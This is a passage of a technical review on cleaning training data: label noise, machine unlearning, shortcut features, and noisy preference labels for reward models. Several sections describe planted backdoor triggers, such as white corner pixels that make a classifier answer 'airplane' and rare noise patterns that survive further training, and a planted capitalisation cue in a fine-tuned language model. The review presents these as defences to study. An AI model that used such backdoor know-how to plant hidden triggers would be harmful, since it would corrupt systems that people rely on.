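The memorisation score also can't be used to decide which images a filter should keep. A sparrow labelled "waterbird" can also score 0.93, since a network gives that answer only if it has trained on that image. Like data attribution, the score can be close to zero for each of two nearly identical photographs even if the pair matters. It also depends on the network, so a dataset has no fixed list of images that every network must memorise. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *What Do Larger Image Classifiers Memorise?* (2023) that larger networks memorised most examples less than smaller ones did, but memorised some examples more.

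The long-tail argument is a stronger reason for caution when a dataset has few errors than when 40% of its labels are wrong, because a larger share of the flagged examples will be rare but correct. Removing these examples may also harm pretrained networks less, because their pretraining data often includes similar images.

### Correcting a model after training

Developers may discover faulty examples only after they have trained a model on them. They can retrain the model without those examples, but this can take a lot of compute. Machine unlearning takes less compute because it adjusts the trained model to behave as if it had never seen those examples.

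Correcting a trained network without retraining it from scratch works well for many label errors. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared five unlearning methods on networks that had trained on noisy labels. On Food-101N, a set of 310,000 food photographs with about 20% label noise, the best method gave each known mislabelled image a random new label and trained the network for ten more epochs. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 73.1% in 41 minutes, while full retraining reached 74.2% in 422 minutes. On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, ten more epochs on only the correctly labelled images raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8%, within half a point of retraining.

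Removing faulty images can also lower accuracy, even when they are identified perfectly. Santana and Cordeiro replaced some CIFAR-10 training images with CIFAR-100 images and gave these random CIFAR-10 labels. With 60% foreign images, a network trained on everything scored 95.1%, and one retrained without the foreign images scored 91.0%. With 30%, the scores were 95.1% and 93.8%. Their explanation is that the network still learns useful visual features from the foreign images, and the random labels don't contradict what it learns about CIFAR-10 classes.

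The explanation is reasonable, but some of the figures are odd. The score before cleaning is the same with 30% and 60% foreign images, although the second dataset has 15,000 fewer CIFAR-10 images. In a third test, with 30% wrong labels and 30% foreign images, the retrained network scored only 75.6%, although it had as many correctly labelled images (20,000) as the one that scored 91.0%. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. Anyone worried about losing such images can keep them without their labels, as DivideMix does.

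### When only some of the faults are known

Most unlearning research concerns privacy, where the people who want their data removed supply a complete list. Developers looking for faulty data rarely have one. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, therefore tested what happens on CIFAR-10 when only 10%, 20% or any larger share of the faulty examples is known. They created two faults:

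- **A trigger.** They turned a few pixels white in the corner of 500 images (1% of the training set) and labelled all of these images "airplane". The white pixels are a shortcut that an attacker could use to make the network answer "airplane" on demand.
- **Swapped labels.** They labelled half of the cats as dogs and half of the dogs as cats, which affects 10% of the training set.

With swapped labels, retraining without the known errors helped more as the known share grew. With the trigger, it didn't help at all until at least 80% of the planted images were known. Until then, more than 100 of them remained in the data, and Mulchandani and Kim's experiments with a line through CIFAR-10 images show that a network can learn a lot from 100 examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also concludes that retraining is no longer the ideal that other methods should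 imitate when the list of faults is incomplete.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the trigger with only 10% of the planted images known. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the known faulty examples than for the rest of the data. But it also lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about nine points, and it did not help with the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found a likely reason in the parameters. For the trigger, a few were up to about 800 times as important for the faulty images as for the others, but for the swapped labels none reached 200 times. A network can store a small white patch in a few parameters, while confusion between cats and dogs affects much more of the network.

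Schoepf and colleagues explain these differences by how much the faulty examples have in common. The network learns only one wrong answer about one image from an undetected random label error, but from an undetected planted trigger it learns a pattern that carries over to every image with the same trigger. This fits Santana and Cordeiro's results with symmetric noise, where accuracy improved steadily as they identified more of the wrong labels, and removing even a quarter of them helped.

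REM, the method that Schoepf and colleagues propose, tries to handle both cases:

1. Add new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
2. Train the original neurons to stop giving the recorded labels of the known faulty examples. This also damages the network's other abilities.
3. Repair the damage by training the enlarged network on all the data. Each example passes through the original neurons and a random selection of the new ones, but all known faulty examples share the same selection, so those neurons learn the fault. Meanwhile, continue to push the original neurons away from the faulty labels.
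4. Delete the new neurons.

The tests of REM used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 faulty images. The faults were random label errors, swaps between two classes, and a trigger, and the share of them known to the method ranged from 10% to 100%. On average, the network corrected with REM classified 81.2% of the faulty images correctly, compared with 53.6% after retraining and 35.3% with no correction. Accuracy on normal test images was about 90% in all three cases. These averages depend on the mix of faults, but REM was also the only method tested that didn't fail badly on any type.

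### Shortcuts that survive deletion

Even a complete list of faulty examples may not help if the developer corrects the trained model instead of retraining it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang and Chaudhuri (2022) planted a pattern in a few training images from one class of MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With their strongest pattern, random noise over the whole image, planting it in three of at least 50,000 training images was enough to make such rises clearly more frequent. Test accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

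They next tried to remove the pattern's effect from networks that had trained on 3 to 100 planted examples. One method trained the networks for another 70 epochs, as long as the original training, without the planted examples. The other used influence estimates to calculate how the parameters would have differed if those examples had been left out. Neither method changed how strongly the networks responded to the pattern by much.

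It makes sense that further training fails, because once the planted examples are gone, no remaining image contains the pattern, so the training loss is the same whether or not the network associates the pattern with a class. The clearest case is a white square planted in a corner that is black in all the remaining images. The weights attached to those pixels have a gradient of zero, so training doesn't change them unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. Retraining from scratch avoids the problem because the new network never learns the association.

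Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, also found that further training on correct images left a trigger fully effective. Their own method, CUTS, deliberately makes the fault worse and then reverses the change. It trains the faulty model briefly on a small set of images with the same kind of fault, and subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in the parameters:

corrected parameters = θ − α × (θ after training on faulty images − θ)

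The method needs none of the original training data. It nearly eliminated the trigger with little loss of accuracy, but the developer has to know what the trigger looks like to make the faulty images.

CUTS can also reduce the effects of label noise, but how much it helps depends heavily on pretraining. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, it raised the accuracy of a pretrained CLIP model from 76.2% to 95.5%, compared with 98.5% for training on correct labels. A ResNet-18 without pretraining improved only from 60.0% to 65.8%, compared with 87.4% for correct labels. On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, CUTS gained 2.8 points, while further training on 1,000 correctly labelled images gained 5.2, so a developer who can get that many correct labels should probably train on them directly.

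As α increased, the correction also began to change the model's answers on training images that counted as correctly labelled. Many of the first images affected were mislabelled in the original dataset or ambiguous, but others were just unusual. This side effect recalls Feldman's argument.

### Checks on a cleaned dataset

The most important check is accuracy for each class and, where group labels exist, for each group, but these measurements are imprecise for small groups. The Waterbirds validation set has only 133 images of waterbirds on land, so if a network's true accuracy on them is 80%, the measured accuracy can easily be off by seven points in either direction. A three-point gain on that group is therefore weak evidence that cleaning helped.

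Removing the same number of examples at random, as Li and colleagues did, shows whether the choice of examples mattered. The networks trained on the cleaned and the randomly reduced data should get the same number of updates. A stricter control randomly removes as many examples from each class as the cleaning method did, which separates the effect of the suspicion score from that of the class sizes. Vysogorets and colleagues ran this control, and random removal often gave better worst-class accuracy than the method whose class sizes it copied.

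People should also inspect a sample of the removed examples to estimate how many were rare but correct. Goel and colleagues recommend carefully inspecting a random sample of the whole dataset as well, because the faults in that sample will be representative of those in the dataset. If 45 of 500 sampled labels are wrong, the noise rate is probably between 6.5% and 11.5%.

Random samples are much less useful for finding rare shortcuts. A sample of 500 from 50,000 images would contain about five of Goel and colleagues' 500 trigger images, but if three examples were planted, it would have only a 3% chance of containing any of them. A reviewer who finds a suspicious pattern can test it directly, as Yang and Chaudhuri did, by adding it to test images from other classes and comparing how the network's answers change before and after cleaning.

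## Does cleaning help language models and the reward models that train them?

Cleaning can improve language models and reward models, but less reliably than it improves image classifiers trained on very noisy labels. In a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, fewer than half of the method-dataset combinations raised the resulting model's average quality score. The most successful methods used judgements from outside the dataset, made by people or a committee of other models. Wrong labels are also harder to identify than in image classification, because two people can reasonably prefer different answers.

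### Reward models as classifiers

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often ask annotators to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a score r. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

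A reward model is in effect a two-class classifier of pairs. The usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

and training minimises −ln P for the recorded choices. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, P is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose A and 2.13 if the annotator chose B.

Preference data can contain both label noise and shortcut features. Annotators' careless choices act as label noise. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, length can become a shortcut feature, and the pairs in which they chose the shorter answer are shortcut-conflicting.

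Small faults in a reward model can have large effects. In theory, the fully trained language model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1 (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets how close the model stays to its starting point. With β at 0.02, an extra reward of 0.1 makes an answer about 148 times as likely relative to its alternatives.

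### A planted cue in sentiment data

Fine-tuned language models also learn shortcuts. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) tested this on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In a chosen share of the training data, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, then fine-tuned two small models on the data. As that share rose from 0 to 99%, accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma 3 1B.

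Llama's 49.0% is about what a network would score using capitalisation alone. SST-2 sentences are normally in lower case, so that network would label them all positive, and about half of them are positive.

Singh's remedy changes the training loss and keeps the data as it is. It finds the directions in the network's internal representation that best predict the label and the cue, then penalises alignment between them. The table gives accuracy without the cue after training with it at 99%. "Speaker" means a prefix of "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:". "Word overlap" is a natural cue in MultiNLI, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first.

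| Cue | Model | Standard training | Singh's penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

Llama's baseline is higher than in the first experiment, probably because this experiment used 10,000 training sentences instead of 2,000. The penalty's gains are exactly 10.0 points in four cases and −0.2 in the other two. That is a strange coincidence across different models and tasks, so the size of the effect needs independent confirmation.

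Singh attributes the null result for the speaker cue to the network storing speaker and sentiment in nearly unrelated directions. Another, simpler reason this cue does less damage is that an ordinary sentence has no speaker prefix, so the cue is absent at test time, whereas lower case points to "positive".

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the training examples that a first model misclassifies. In the capitalisation task, the first Llama model misclassified only 7 of 10,000 training sentences, although about 100 lacked the planted cue, so the method had few examples to upweight. A suspicion score based on that model's errors would have the same problem.

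### How noisy preference labels are

Estimates of noise in preference data vary enormously. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, applied confident learning to five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
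| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures are doubtful as error rates. The listed number of HH-RLHF examples is twice the number of comparisons in the training set, which suggests that the detector judged each answer without seeing the other answer in the pair. If so, it would mark many correct labels as wrong, because a mediocre answer can be correctly preferred to a bad one.

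Agreement is also low when measured directly. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people judged pairs from HH-RLHF and agreed with the recorded labels 56.1% of the time. The dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. Disagreement overstates the error rate, because either person may be wrong. If every pair had one correct answer and both people erred independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 25% of the time.

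Some errors are systematic. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback affected the choice of preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu randomly flipped between 0 and 50% of the preference labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% flipped. The average gap in score between the chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. For DeBERTa it halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped, and for Gemma when 32.6% were.

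Symmetric noise should have this effect, because at rates below 50% it shrinks the better answer's lead without reversing it. If 90% of annotators prefer answer A, an ideal model scores A higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. With about 19% of labels flipped, the labels favor A only 75% of the time, and the gap falls to 1.1. An ideal model's gap would halve by the time 25% of labels were flipped, if not sooner, so Gemma's greater tolerance needs another explanation.

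A uniformly smaller gap would do little harm, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, which developers can adjust. But noise also changed the rankings. At 10% noise, the preferred answer changed in 11% of pairs, though accuracy changed much less because changes for the better and for the worse nearly cancelled out. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit, as measured by a model trained on the unflipped labels, shrank as noise increased and vanished at 50%, while the noisy models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers.

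When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, flipping close pairs (those with the smallest score gaps) almost destroyed the signal, while flipping clear pairs (those with the largest gaps) left it mostly intact. This is probably because clear pairs, like easy images, soon stop contributing much to training. The more damaging flips are also harder for filters to detect. If a model's score gap is 0.2, flipping the label raises the loss only from 0.60 to 0.80, compared with a rise from 0.05 to 3.05 for a gap of 3.

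Label noise also came with greater reliance on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. Labels flipped half of the time carry no information, even about length, so the preference for length must come from somewhere else, such as pretraining. The 0.39 correlation therefore can't be evidence that wrong labels push networks towards shortcuts, although the increase resembles what that theory predicts.

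*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly gradual decline with a different kind of noise. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of the training labels were made arbitrary. With two possible labels, this would leave about 25% of the training labels wrong.

Standard remedies for label noise also work on reward models. Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured how much of the variation in correct test labels each method's predictions explained:

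| Method | Approach | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 8.7% | 39.5% | 64.2% |
| Co-teaching | Filtering in each batch | 11.9% | 41.6% | 67.1% |
| ε-softmax | Robust loss | 25.1% | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Robust DivideMix | Keeps suspect examples without labels | 26.3% | 45.1% | 73.1% |
| SelectiveRM | Partial optimal transport | 30.8% | 46.1% | 77.2% |

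SelectiveRM, the paper's own method, compares each recorded label with the model's predictions for similar answers and leaves the worst-matching share of the data out of training. DivideMix had a large lead over robust losses on CIFAR-10N but has none in these experiments. This may be partly because they trained only a small network on fixed embeddings from an existing reward model, so unlabelled answers couldn't improve the features.

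### Length bias and its overcorrection

Not all reward models favour long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A model without length bias should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. An older DeBERTa model did much better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models did worse when it was verbose, choosing the concise incorrect answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

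The bias toward longer answers can be mild. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five answers each, and the preferred answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The longest answer won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Answers became shorter but also more overconfident, and accuracy on open trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, so developers have to examine the language model's answers after training it on the corrected reward. They surveyed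 30 published remedies and found that none had been reported with this evidence.

Group balancing by length needs no hand-labeled groups, since a program can count words. But unlike the background in Waterbirds, length is partly relevant. Raters prefer some long answers because those answers contain more useful information, and balancing would remove part of that signal along with the shortcut.

### A benchmark of preference cleaning

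Yeh and Li's *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) is the broadest direct test of cleaning. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets, trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version with DPO, and used a separate reward model to score its answers. The table gives average scores for some of the methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
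|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Language model as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Language model as judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest score gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

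Across 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning raised the score in 22 of 52 cases. The only method that helped on every dataset was removing the pairs in which most of six public reward models disagreed with the label. This method helped in 26 of 28 cases with seven other training algorithms, and in 11 of 16 with four other base models.

The "smallest score gap" method is closest to the loss-based filters used on images, because its reward models are trained on the suspect data itself. On UltraFeedback, its score fell steadily from 3.99 to 3.73 as the share of data removed rose from 10% to 40%, and was always below the score without cleaning. This fits the general pattern that filtering does more harm than good when few labels are wrong.

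There are two reasons to be cautious about the benchmark's results. First, the final judge is a reward model, so the committee method may benefit from using models that score responses similarly. Second, label quality does not easily explain the results for PKU-SafeRLHF. Removing only the pairs that all six models rejected halved the score, but removing every pair that a majority rejected, which includes those same pairs, raised it by a third. Scores may therefore vary widely between training runs.

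### Removing or flipping

Removing flagged preference pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons by Yeh and Li, even though a preference has only two possible labels, so flipping a wrong one always gives the right one. One reason is that some flagged labels are correct, and flipping spoils them, as automatic relabelling does with images. The other is that some pairs have no good label. Yeh and Li inspected 50 flagged HelpSteer2 examples and found many vague or empty prompts, to which both answers were generic or made up.

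Flipping labels can still help. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that contradicted a model's predictions, which made up 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a set of summaries. This raised the trained model's win rate against the model before preference training from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR.

### Smaller curated sets against larger raw ones

The strongest case for careful curation is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which kept 26 million of its original 40 million preference pairs. People checked a small part of the data, and language models labelled more of it using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Reward models trained on these labels then helped decide which of the remaining pairs to keep.

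In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data did not improve the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of that version), outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Those two models also differ in their base model and data source, so the failure of the uncurated pairs is better evidence that curation matters. Flipping the preference labels of discarded pairs and adding them back raised the final model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

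The quality of the checking mattered a great deal. In one round of curation, filtering by language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3. A separate test compared ways of organising the human work:

| Human curation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (seed data only) | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and answers | 71.4 |
| They also get guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
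| They also use search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

Human review is therefore no guarantee of clean data. Annotators without guidelines or tools added only 0.4 points.

### Pruning text by difficulty

Removing hard examples helped in one text classification study, possibly for an unexpected reason. Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*, trained BERT, a small language model, to detect sexism using 8,272 non-sexist and 1,269 sexist texts. The table shows macro-F1 after removing 15% of the data, with EL2N as the measure of difficulty. The last three columns give results on test sets from other sources.

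| Texts removed | Same source | EXIST | EDOS | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| Random | 69.2 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 34.8 |
| Easiest of both classes | 65.1 | 39.4 | 52.4 | 38.4 |
| Hardest of both classes | 78.4 | 51.6 | 60.9 | 52.8 |
| Hardest non-sexist | 78.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 51.7 |
| Easiest non-sexist | 73.6 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 44.5 |

The gains on HateCheck were not statistically significant. Elsewhere, removing the hardest texts of both classes gave significant improvements, but removing 60% of the data usually lost much of the gain.

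Many of the hardest non-sexist texts were sexist sentences that someone had minimally edited to reverse their meaning, so they still contained phrases typical of sexist texts. Like waterbirds on land, these examples contradict the shortcut, which here is to label a text sexist because it contains such phrases. Removing them should therefore hurt the model's performance.

Pruning could have helped by shifting the classifier's threshold. Sexist texts make up 13% of the training set but 48% of EXIST. Labeling every EXIST text non-sexist would score about 34, and BERT without pruning scored 40.5, so it probably missed most of the sexist texts. Removing non-sexist texts that resemble sexist ones makes the network more likely to label a text sexist. Lowering the threshold might have the same effect without deleting any data.

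### When there is no correct label

Cleaning an image dataset moves its labels closer to a correct answer that exists independently of the annotators, but many preferences have no such answer. Wu cites earlier work in which over 30% of preference examples showed disagreements that had systematic causes rather than resulting from random error.

Treating differences in people's preferences as noise can turn a slight majority into a strong preference in the reward model. Suppose 55% of people prefer a detailed answer and 45% a brief one. A reward model that learned these proportions would score the detailed answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If a filter removes every vote for the brief answer, nothing in the remaining data limits that gap, and the language model learns to give everyone the detailed answer.

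Individual preferences can be unstable too. When Wu's study asked participants to justify a choice, it sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of 200 such swaps, and many defended the answer they had rejected.

The lack of a correct label also makes cleaning hard to evaluate. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they couldn't measure what share of the bad labels each method found, or how many good ones it removed. Asking several people about the same pair would help separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. If five new annotators all contradict the recorded choice, it is probably a mistake, whereas a three-to-two split suggests a real disagreement that the training data should keep.
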